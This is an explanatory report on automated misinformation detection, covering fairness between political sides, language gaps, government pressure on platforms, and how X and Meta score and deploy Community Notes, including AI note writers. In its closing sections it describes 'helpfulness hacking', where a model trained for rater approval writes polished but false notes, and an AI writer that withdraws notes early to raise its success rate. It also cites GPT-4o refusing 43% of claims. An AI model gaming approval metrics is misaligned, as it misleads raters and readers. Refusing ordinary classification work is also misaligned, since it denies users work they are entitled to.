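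The second side gets more than twice as many flags, although accurate posts from both sides are equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Precision also differs, and the first side could fairly complain that most of the flags on its posts are wrong. When one side has a larger share of false posts than the other, no detector that wrongly flags some accurate posts can have the same recall, false-positive rate and precision for both, so a platform has to choose which of these to equalise.

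Equalising the number of flags would require a higher threshold for the side that is flagged more often, so its readers would see more falsehoods. Neumann and colleagues make this point about Facebook, which reportedly relaxed some standards after conservatives complained of bias. The change helped conservative publishers but harmed conservative readers.

A detector could still be biased. One side may share more misinformation while the detector also wrongly flags more of that side's accurate articles, as the misinfo-general model did with right-leaning publishers. To measure this bias separately, a platform would need to have people check random samples of posts from each side, then compare the detector's false-positive rates.

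### Weaker protection outside English

Fact-checkers are scarce in much of the world. Neumann and colleagues cite a count of about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America and 133 in Europe, compared with 25 in Africa and 19 in Asia. The figures are several years old and don't account for the size of each organisation, but a gap that wide affects everything that depends on fact-checks, including training labels, claim matching and searches for evidence.

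Detectors trained on labelled text do worse in languages with few labelled examples. *PolyTruth* (2025) compares five multilingual models. Most had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 in languages such as Spanish, English and French. But the F1 score of mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, fell from an average of 0.83 in languages with plenty of training data to 0.61 in languages such as Greek, Bulgarian and Slovak, which had only a few hundred examples each. These are official EU languages, so speakers of languages with fewer resources may be even worse off.

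Language models have the same weakness. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) tested eight models on 1,500 claims, each in the same eight languages. All eight models judged claims best in English. The gap was widest in the smallest models, and Llama-3B did no better than guessing in Arabic. The paper's remedy, RoSh, assumes a model may already hold the right answer in its internal numbers but fail to express it. RoSh closed 75% of the gap on average and brought Llama-3B's Arabic score almost up to its English one. The models had at most 70 billion parameters, so these results don't show how large the gap is in the strongest current systems.

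A simpler remedy is to translate claims into English first. According to *Hallucination to Truth* (2025), a review of the field, this often raises accuracy, even for claims that involve sources in other languages. But translation can't supply a local fact-check that nobody has written, and it may lose the joke or slang that gives a post its meaning.

Claim matching adds another bias. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) covers 20 languages and reports that search models return some popular fact-checks for many different posts and rarely return less common ones. A system can therefore score well on average but protect poorly against rumours that circulate only in a small community.

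Some models also decline to answer. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in multiple languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, but it refused to classify 43% of the claims. GPT-4o is now old, but comparing a system's accuracy across languages can still mislead if the comparison ignores how many claims the system left out.

F1 and accuracy don't show whether a weak detector for Greek or Arabic misses more hoaxes, flags more honest posts or does both. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, published in November 2026, notes that most research still focuses on English and a few other well-resourced languages.

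### How governments can influence a detector

A government can influence what a detector flags without running it, by passing a law, paying for research, or threatening a company in private.

A law can do this without mentioning any particular post. In the earlier example, a wrong demotion had a weight of 6 and a miss had a weight of 3, which gave a threshold of 0.67. Suppose a law imposes a fine for each miss that adds 9 to its weight, but no fine for a wrong demotion. The threshold falls to 6/(6 + 12), or 0.33, and nearly two thirds of the posts just above it would be accurate. A law that also penalised wrong demotions would raise the threshold again.

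Critics of the EU's Digital Services Act fear this effect. The Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to elections, public debate and public health. The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. A separate code on disinformation, which became part of the Act's framework in July 2025, contains voluntary commitments to cut advertising income from disinformation and work with fact-checkers. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, argues that the fines make companies remove too much content. It also objects to "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports platforms must handle first, because governments fund many of them.

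In the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), US House Republicans say that the Commission has used more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020 to press platforms into changing their rules worldwide. Democrats had answered an earlier Republican report in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, arguing that the Act requires companies to remove illegal content, much as American law does for child sexual abuse material and copyright violations.

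That answer is right about the rules on illegal content, but it doesn't cover the duty to reduce systemic risks, which can involve lawful posts. The Act does count harm to freedom of expression among those risks and gives users rights of appeal. The accuracy figures that platforms publish under the Act are too inconsistent to show whether it leads them to remove too much.

Some national laws against false news let the government decide which posts are labelled false. Singapore's 2019 law lets a minister order whoever wrote a post, or the platform, to publish a correction. The government first used it that November, against Brad Bowyer, an opposition politician who had questioned the independence of state investment companies. Days later, Facebook obeyed an order to label an overseas critic's post with a notice that the government considered it false. These orders are milder than removal,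 because the original posts could stay up and the writers could challenge the orders in court. But a detector trained on such labels would learn to predict which posts ministers call false.

In 2022, Turkey made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to spread false information that concerns matters such as security or public order and could disturb the peace. That December, a court jailed a local journalist, Sinan Aygül, pending trial over a report of child sexual abuse, although he had withdrawn it and apologised. He later received a ten-month sentence. A platform under such a law has good reason to set a low threshold for flagging posts about the police or the army.

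### The American dispute

In February 2024, Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee accused the National Science Foundation, which funds American research, of paying for tools "to Censor Online Speech 'At Scale'". According to The Washington Times (2024), they counted nearly $40 million in grants, including $13 million for three universities and a software company. The University of Michigan received $750,000 for WiseDex, a tool to help platforms enforce their rules on misinformation.

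Science Committee Democrats called the report a "baseless partisan attack" and said that researchers, including students, had received death threats, according to Rep. Valerie Foushee's office (2024).

Awarding a grant doesn't remove posts, so evidence of censorship would have to show officials choosing the claims, thresholds or penalties. The Republicans still have a reasonable concern about what gets built. In testimony to the Senate in 2025, the journalist Ben Weingarten objected that the whole system rests on "subjective judgments about what news and views are legitimate". Because so much training data comes from PolitiFact, a bias in its choices could spread to many detectors.

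In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and several individuals said that federal officials had coerced platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19, the 2020 election and Hunter Biden's laptop. A district judge ordered officials to stop, and an appeals court narrowed the order but largely agreed. In June 2024, the Supreme Court reversed the appeals court's decision by six votes to three because the plaintiffs lacked standing. They hadn't shown that government pressure had caused the moderation they complained of and was likely to do so again. The majority noted that platforms had their own reasons to moderate. The Court didn't decide whether any pressure had broken the law.

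The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. The *Consent Decree*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana, bars three agencies, including the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, from using threats of punishment to make five platforms suppress protected speech. It lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs' own posts. Officials may still tell a platform that a post is false.

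Senator Eric Schmitt, who had brought the case as Missouri's attorney general, announced in a statement from his office that the settlement "Concludes Federal Government Censored Americans’ Protected Speech". The text doesn't support this, because under its terms the settlement should not be read as an admission. Renée DiResta (2026), writing in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that both sides wanted the same story by then, so nobody tested the claims. DiResta was a defendant in a separate lawsuit over research on disinformation, so she isn't a neutral observer, but the argument about the text is easy to check and correct. The lack of an admission doesn't clear the Biden administration, though, and no court did either.

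A second settlement, from April 2026, matters more for detection. Texas and two conservative outlets, the Daily Wire and the Federalist, had sued the State Department for supporting NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which had rated the outlets unreliable. NewsGuard said that none of the department's money had paid for its ratings of American publications, and no court ruled on whether the support made the government responsible for the ratings. According to DiResta, the settlement bars the department until 2036 from funding, promoting or recommending tools meant to suppress, demote or "fact-check" Americans' protected speech. The department can still develop and use tools against foreign threats. A ban on funding is also government influence, because it affects which detectors get built and which falsehoods they cover.

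The Trump administration has faced similar accusations. Kae Rosado ran a Facebook group that reported sightings of immigration officers around Chicago, and Mark Hodges made an app for sharing videos of their operations. In 2026 they sued over government demands that led platforms to take both down, and they won a preliminary order (Techdirt, *Court To Bondi*, 2026). On 12 November the government agreed to make the order permanent, according to *VICTORY*, a statement by FIRE, the free-speech group that represented them. The government targeted information about public officials, and its pressure on the platforms didn't depend on a misinformation detector.

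Both parties now have reasons to want limits on "jawboning", which is informal government pressure on private companies. In September 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee voted 18–10 for the JAWBONE Act, as Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports. The bill would let people sue agencies and officials who coerce platforms, and create a public database of government communications with platforms, broadcasters and AI companies. Senator Maria Cantwell objected that the bill might make it illegal for an official to ask a company to stop its model from explaining uranium enrichment. The database seems particularly useful, since the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost largely because they couldn't trace a platform's decision to an official's request.

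### Do people stop posting?

People may avoid a subject after one of their posts is wrongly flagged, or after seeing this happen to someone else. Meta reduces the reach of all of an account's posts after repeated "False" ratings, which gives people a reason to be careful. This harm is hard to measure because posts that people decide not to write leave no record.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), the most relevant study I know of, analysed 412 million Facebook comments. It compared comments that scored just above the threshold for automatic action with otherwise very similar comments just below it. After a deletion, users broke the rules less often. They also commented less, but this effect wore off sooner than the drop in rule-breaking. Hiding a comment had little measurable effect on rule-breaking or commenting. This is fairly strong evidence that a single deletion does not lastingly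 reduce how much people comment overall. However, the study covered all of Facebook's rules, not misinformation in particular, and did not test whether people stopped commenting on certain subjects.

Evidence from surveillance suggests the opposite. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. People evidently can avoid lawful material when they think someone is watching, but a warning label is much less threatening than government surveillance.

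The evidence that misinformation detectors cause self-censorship is weak and indirect. The risk is probably greatest where a flag can lead to prison, as in Turkey, and for people who earn their living from an account. Platforms could test for self-censorship by repeating the comparison around the threshold for misinformation and checking whether authors returned to the same subject.

### When doing nothing silences people

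Leaving falsehoods alone can also keep people from speaking or taking part. A post with a false polling date can cause someone to miss an election. A false accusation can drive its target offline or lead to violence. Neumann and colleagues cite a case in India in which rumours on WhatsApp led a mob to murder the people described in them. These harms may fall hardest on groups whose languages and concerns the detector covers worst.

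The argument is strongest for checkable claims about voting or identifiable people, where the harm is specific and a correction can come quickly. It is much weaker for disputed questions such as the origin of COVID-19, where a platform that acts too early may silence the side that turns out to be right. It also does not always justify removal, since a label or correction may protect the target while leaving the author free to answer.

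## Human review, crowd rating and appeals

A platform can involve people at four points after a detector scores content. Fact-checkers can work through a list ranked by the detector, moderators can approve each flag before the platform acts on it, a crowd can vote on a proposed correction, and authors can appeal after the platform acts.

| Arrangement | Error it mainly reduces | Speed | Who does the work |
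|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking posts for fact-checkers | Missed misinformation | Hours to days | Professional fact-checkers |
| Review before action | Wrong flags | Minutes per post, plus the wait | Paid moderators |
| Crowd rating | Wrong or one-sided corrections | Usually hours | Volunteers |
| Appeal | Wrong flags that have already taken effect | Days to months | The author, then the platform |

Ranking posts for fact-checkers to review harms authors least, because a bad ranking only wastes the fact-checkers' time, as long as the platform doesn't act on the posts while they wait. But the list may be too long for them to finish. Meta's classifier put the fake Haifa video in the fact-checkers' queue on the day it appeared, and none of them reviewed it.

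Human review before action only partly corrects for a poor detector. The hypothetical detector made 450,000 correct flags and 1.99 million wrong ones in a day. If moderators approve 90% of the correct flags and reject 90% of the wrong ones, the platform acts on 405,000 false posts and 199,000 accurate ones, and precision rises from 18% to 67%. If rushed moderators approve the same share of correct flags but reject only half of the wrong ones, precision is 29%.

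### What Meta replaced, and where

Meta stopped third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, three months after announcing the change, and the first Community Notes began to appear on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. A note adds information to a post but doesn't reduce its reach, whereas a "False" rating did.

The fact-checking programme continues in other countries, including the 16 in Latin America where Meta is testing notes. People there can sign up as contributors, but the public can't yet see any notes. The Oversight Board has asked Meta to keep fact-checkers alongside notes, warning that notes alone can't adequately replace them and may lead to real-world harm, according to The Straits Times.

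Mündges (2026) points out in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that users outside the United States don't see the notes Americans write, and that Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country. A false story from an American publisher can therefore reach a reader in Portugal with neither a note nor a label. Mündges has a stake in this because he coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, but Meta's own rules support his point.

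Meta says that contributors produced more than 50,000 Community Notes in about a year and a half. In the EU, Meta put fact-check labels on 49.34 million pieces of content in 2025 alone. Mündges thinks claim matching is the main reason for the difference, since each Community Note needs its own writer and raters.

*Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports a Meta spokesperson's claim that the company now labels twice as many American posts a day with notes as it did under its old fact-checking programme. Notes average fewer than 100 a day, while fact-check labels in the EU average about 135,000. Even allowing for the larger European market and recent growth in notes, the claim is hard to reconcile with these figures unless Meta's comparison leaves out copied labels.

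The number of notes also doesn't show whether they cover the same falsehoods as professional fact-checks. Mantzarlis found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had fact-checked since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. AFP's choices aren't a random sample of misinformation, and Meta replied that its programme is newer than X's and needs time. Still, the posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud.

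### How a crowd's ratings become a decision

X doesn't simply count votes. Its program predicts how each person will rate each note, from 0 for "not helpful" to 1 for "helpful", using a formula that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) published in *Birdwatch*, named after the system's pilot version:

predicted rating = μ + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor).

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and the rater intercept is how generous a particular rater is. The rater factor places that person on a scale of viewpoints, which the program estimates from past ratings without using anyone's stated politics. The note factor shows which end of the scale a note appeals to. The note intercept is the approval that viewpoint and generosity don't explain. X displays a note if its intercept is high enough, with a threshold of 0.4 according to Indicator.

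Suppose two people write notes on the bridge hoax. One writes, "Another lie from people who hate this government. The bridge is open." The other writes, "This photograph shows a bridge in another country ten years ago." Let μ be 0.3, all the rater intercepts be 0, and the rater factor be −1 for government supporters and +1 for opponents.

| Note | Supporters who find it helpful | Opponents who find it helpful | All raters | Note factor | Note intercept | Displayed? |
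|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 6 of 6 | 0 of 2 | 6 of 8 | −0.5 | 0.20 | No |
| Plain | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 0 | 0.45 | Yes |

For the angry note, the formula has to give 1 for supporters and 0 for opponents. With note intercept i and note factor f, 0.3 + i − f = 1 and 0.3 + i + f = 0, so i = 0.2 and f = −0.5. For the plain note, both sides average 0.75, so the factor is 0 and the intercept is 0.45. A majority vote couldn't separate the notes, because six of eight people liked each one.

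The real program estimates all these terms together, and it pulls each note's score towards zero. This pull matters most for notes with few ratings, as Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, explain. If k ratings exceed what the other terms predict by an average of e, and λ is the strength of the pull, the score is

ke / (k + λ).

With e = 0.48 and an invented λ of 5, a note would score 0.39 after 22 ratings, and X would hide it. After 51 ratings it would score 0.44, and X would display it, although people liked it equally well both times.

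Requiring agreement across viewpoints makes it harder for one political camp to attach its own notes to opponents' posts, but it also lets a camp block an accurate note it dislikes. Mündges calls this a veto for partisans. An additional filter on X holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines. Crowd rating therefore makes fewer wrong corrections but misses more needed ones, probably most often on divisive claims.

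According to *Facebook Community Notes*, contributors to Meta's version can't change or withdraw a rating, even if they later learn that a note they approved is wrong.

### A note that arrives after a day

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, tracked 40,074 posts on X for which someone had proposed a note between March and June 2023. Only 6,753 (16.9%) ever displayed a note.

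For each of those posts, the researchers built a comparison from posts whose proposed notes never appeared. They weighted these posts so that their combined history of views, likes, replies and reposts nearly matched that of the noted post up to the moment its note appeared. Any later difference is their estimate of the note's effect. As a check, they pretended that each note had appeared an hour earlier, and found no effect during that hour.

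A note reduced new reposts by 45.7% and new views by 14.0% in the 48 hours after it appeared. Over the whole life of the post, the reductions were 11.4% and 5.7%, because much of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

| Age of the post when the note appeared | Reduction in later reposts | Reduction in all reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 12 hours | 49.4% | 24.7% |
| 12 to 23 hours | 43.3% | 11.9% |
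| 23 to 47 hours | 38.4% | 4.2% |
| More than 47 hours | 1.5% | 0.03% |

Each row covers a quarter of the posts, so half of the notes took more than about 23 hours. The oldest posts got more views and replies than expected after a note was added, perhaps because the note drew attention to something people had forgotten.

X has since sped up its scoring and begun to attach existing notes automatically to posts that reuse an image or link. In newer data, a note that reached a verdict typically did so about six hours after someone wrote it, though one in ten took nearly two days. These figures exclude the time it takes someone to notice the post and write the note.

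### AI note writers

X admitted the first AI writer to Community Notes on 2 September 2025. Miller and colleagues describe an entry test in which a developer's program submits 50 trial notes on posts that users have flagged, sometimes just by asking Grok whether a post is true. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and 98% must pass a filter for abuse. A model also scores whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion, but no part of the test checks whether the notes are true.

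After that, a writer's daily allowance depends on its ratings. X subtracts the number of notes that raters rejected from the number it displayed, then divides by the total, excluding recent notes with very few ratings. A writer with a result of 10% may publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may publish 500. Of 65 accounts that had started the process, 32 had published a note and 19 were still active.

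The largest writer, from Miller's own team, also withdraws its notes if early ratings suggest that they will fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026 it produced 52% of displayed notes with only 22% of all ratings. It was also quick, writing the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where it had competition. These figures come from the company that owns both the writer and the platform, but outsiders can check many of them because X publishes its notes and ratings.

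Li and Bakker, who have also written a paper with X's staff, ran a separate test from November 2025 to January 2026. Their AI note writer used one language model to search and another to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, write it. It produced no note for 29.0% of posts because it judged them unlikely to mislead anyone, and none for another 6.9% because it lacked evidence. The researchers compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

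A larger study, *AI Writers on Community Notes*, suggests the opposite about how often AI notes appear. It covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026 and was published by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets.

| | Li and Bakker | R Street Institute |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 1,614, from one writer | 31,464, from 24 accounts |
| Human notes | 1,332, on the same posts | 392,451, on any post |
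| AI notes displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Human notes displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement comes from the human notes. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that users had flagged often enough for X to pass them to AI writers. On posts with both human and AI notes, 66% of the human notes came first, and earlier notes collect more ratings. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes. That gap is large enough to matter because the program marks down notes with few ratings.

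R Street counted every human note, including those on posts that few people saw. In 17.6% of them, the writer argued that a post was not misleading, which AI writers cannot do. So 8.9% fairly describes human notes in general but is a poor basis for comparing people and programs on the same task. The AI figures differ less, and that difference could arise simply because Li and Bakker tested only one AI writer.

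Li and Bakker analysed individual ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Their AI notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among centrist and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The researchers also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes scored 0.21 and human notes 0.18, but the shares of AI and human notes that would have qualified for display weren't significantly different.

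AI notes also seem to use volunteers' time more efficiently. R Street found that it took 304 ratings to produce one displayed AI note and 908 to produce one displayed human note. At the institute's assumed 90 seconds per rating, that is about 8 hours of volunteer work for an AI note and 23 for a human note. Some of this advantage must again come from AI writers working only on flagged posts.

Notes that people and AI write together have worked less well so far. In February 2026, X introduced notes that Grok drafts and then revises in response to suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied all 19,146 versions and found that feedback improved them. But X displayed only 1.8% of the joint notes, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of those by people alone. The joint notes had a median of five raters, and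 most people who rated a first draft did not rate the second. The tool may still be useful, since 76.5% of the posts it covered had no other proposed note.

### Why "helpful" doesn't mean "accurate"

All these comparisons measure success mainly by rater approval. R Street goes furthest, treating the share of notes that succeed among those with a final verdict as a measure of quality. AI notes did much better by that measure, 88.8% to 68.5%. But the calculation leaves out notes that split raters politically, and a writer can improve its result by withdrawing weak notes before the verdict, as X's own writer now does.

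The angry note about the bridge was true, and raters would have rejected it for its tone. The opposite error, approving a false note because it reads well, is more dangerous. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom work on Community Notes at X, warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained to win approval learns to write neutral, well-sourced notes that are wrong. X's largest note writer fits this description, since its developers trained it on what people had previously found helpful.

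There is some evidence that approved notes are usually accurate. In a 2024 study cited by Miller and colleagues, Allen and colleagues judged 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The study appeared before AI began writing notes and covered a subject with plenty of authoritative sources.

In Li and Bakker's data, people who didn't fully approve of a note could tick a reason. They marked AI notes as incorrect about as often (24.0%) as human ones (22.6%), but ticked "missing or unreliable sources" less often for AI notes. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from tone and sourcing than from getting facts right.

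The most common complaint specific to AI notes is that they were unnecessary. Raters ticked this reason in 36.6% of cases for AI notes and 25.7% for human ones, often because the note's writer had taken a joke or an opinion literally. R Street describes a note that correctly gave a public figure's location, under a post that was about what people had discussed at the event. Such a note marks a legitimate post as misleading even though the note itself is accurate.

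Raters catch many mistakes. One AI writer apparently had no information about Donald Trump's second term, and raters kept its note off the platform, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). But a rejected note can still do harm. In October 2025 an AI writer proposed a note that wrongly dated a new MSNBC video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. X never displayed the note publicly, but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz used the claim in a post he later deleted.

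### Will people keep writing notes?

AI writers can propose notes but can't rate them, so every AI note needs human raters. If raters spend their time on AI notes, fewer human notes get enough ratings to appear, and their writers may give up. An analysis that Indicator describes supports the idea that writers are discouraged when their notes don't appear. It compared newcomers whose first note scored just above the display threshold with those whose first note scored just below it and was presumably about as good. Having the note published made newcomers 5% more likely to write another.

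However, the decline began before AI writers arrived, so they can't be the original cause, although they could make it worse. Among people who wrote their first note in the first half of 2023, 63% were still active six months later, compared with 44% of those who started in the second half of 2024. The share of notes that X published also fell, from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025.

R Street found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew, and concluded that AI was adding to human work instead of displacing it. Miller and colleagues agree. They point out that 42% of posts with a displayed note had only AI notes, and infer that people saw those notes and felt no need to write their own, but displacement would produce the same pattern.

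Their figures even suggest that the number of displayed notes written by people may have fallen. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If X's own AI writer still produced 52% of them, as it did in June, everyone else produced about 0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89 times as many as before AI writers arrived. That remainder includes notes by other AI writers, so displayed notes by people probably fell by more than a tenth. This estimate combines figures from different months, and the earlier decline may explain the whole drop. R Street's data also end in March 2026, when AI wrote about an eighth of new notes, whereas by June X's own writer alone wrote 41%.

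Fewer human writers would matter even if the total number of notes kept rising. In June, 30% of posts with a displayed note had no AI-written note, and Miller and colleagues write that human notes often do best on subjects that change quickly or require a feel for context.

### Reasons, complaints and outside review in the EU

An author who gets an unwanted Community Note mostly depends on other users to vote it down. For other kinds of moderation, the EU's Digital Services Act gives people three rights.

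A platform that removes or demotes a post, or cuts off its income, must tell the author why. It must name the rule involved and say whether software found the post or made the decision. The author, or anyone who reported a post that the platform left up, then has at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform can't use software alone to decide a complaint. Either of them can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. This costs the user little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

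These rights have practical value, since platforms reversed 30% of the decisions that users appealed, and outside bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

Crowd-rated notes and appeals are slow compared with how fast misinformation spreads. A note added to a two-day-old post barely affects how many people share it, because most of the sharing is over. A successful appeal would come too late to restore the post's reach for the same reason. It can still restore an account's standing or income, so it helps a regular publisher more than someone with a single urgent post.

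The Act's list of restrictions also doesn't mention warning labels. Meta's American system adds notes to posts without demoting them. If Meta brought that system to Europe, an author whose post received a wrong note might have a weaker claim to an explanation or an outside review than an author whose post is rated "False" has today.

### Rules for deployment

Critics and researchers have proposed various rules for using these systems. Four come up repeatedly, and the evidence for them is uneven.

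Developers should test a system on current posts before it affects anyone, because classifiers with near-perfect scores have failed on new subjects and researchers have rarely tested them on live posts. A platform can let a detector score new posts for a few weeks without acting on the scores, while people check a random sample. Live tests can also reveal other problems. Li and Bakker's experiment showed that AI notes were at a disadvantage because they arrived late, which no offline benchmark would have shown.

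The platform also needs to decide in advance what would count as passing the test. Meta's trial in Latin America is cautious in one respect, since nobody sees the notes yet. But as Mündges observes, the company hasn't said how many viral falsehoods the notes must cover, or how quickly they must appear in an election week, for the trial to succeed.

Platforms should publish error rates, including misses, because this lets other people find problems. Most of the research on notes in this section exists because X releases the underlying data. No study here shows that publication by itself makes a system more accurate, and some published figures reveal little. Reports under the Digital Services Act are inconsistent, and Meta's announcement that 200 million Americans saw a note in July 2026 gives no way to work out how many falsehoods went without one.

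When a system's confidence is low, it should take a mild action that is easy to reverse. One reason is that a wrong removal does more harm than a wrong label. Mild measures can also work. Slaughter and colleagues found that a note nearly halves further reposts while leaving the post up. But it reduces further views by only 14%, which may not be enough for a post promoting a dangerous fake cure. Platforms can also withhold strikes after automatic removals, as YouTube mostly did in 2020.

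Finally, people outside the company should audit the system. X's early experiment found that notes made individual users 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost a misleading post. But Slaughter and colleagues, working outside the company, showed that notes reduced reposts over a post's whole life by only 11.4%, because the notes came so late. One of these researchers has also written papers with X's staff, so the audit was not fully independent. Mantzarlis counted AFP's fact-checks and also found a gap that Meta had not mentioned in its announcement.

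The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors need a random sample of the posts the system left alone. Without access to all posts, Slaughter and colleagues couldn't estimate how many misleading ones never got a note.
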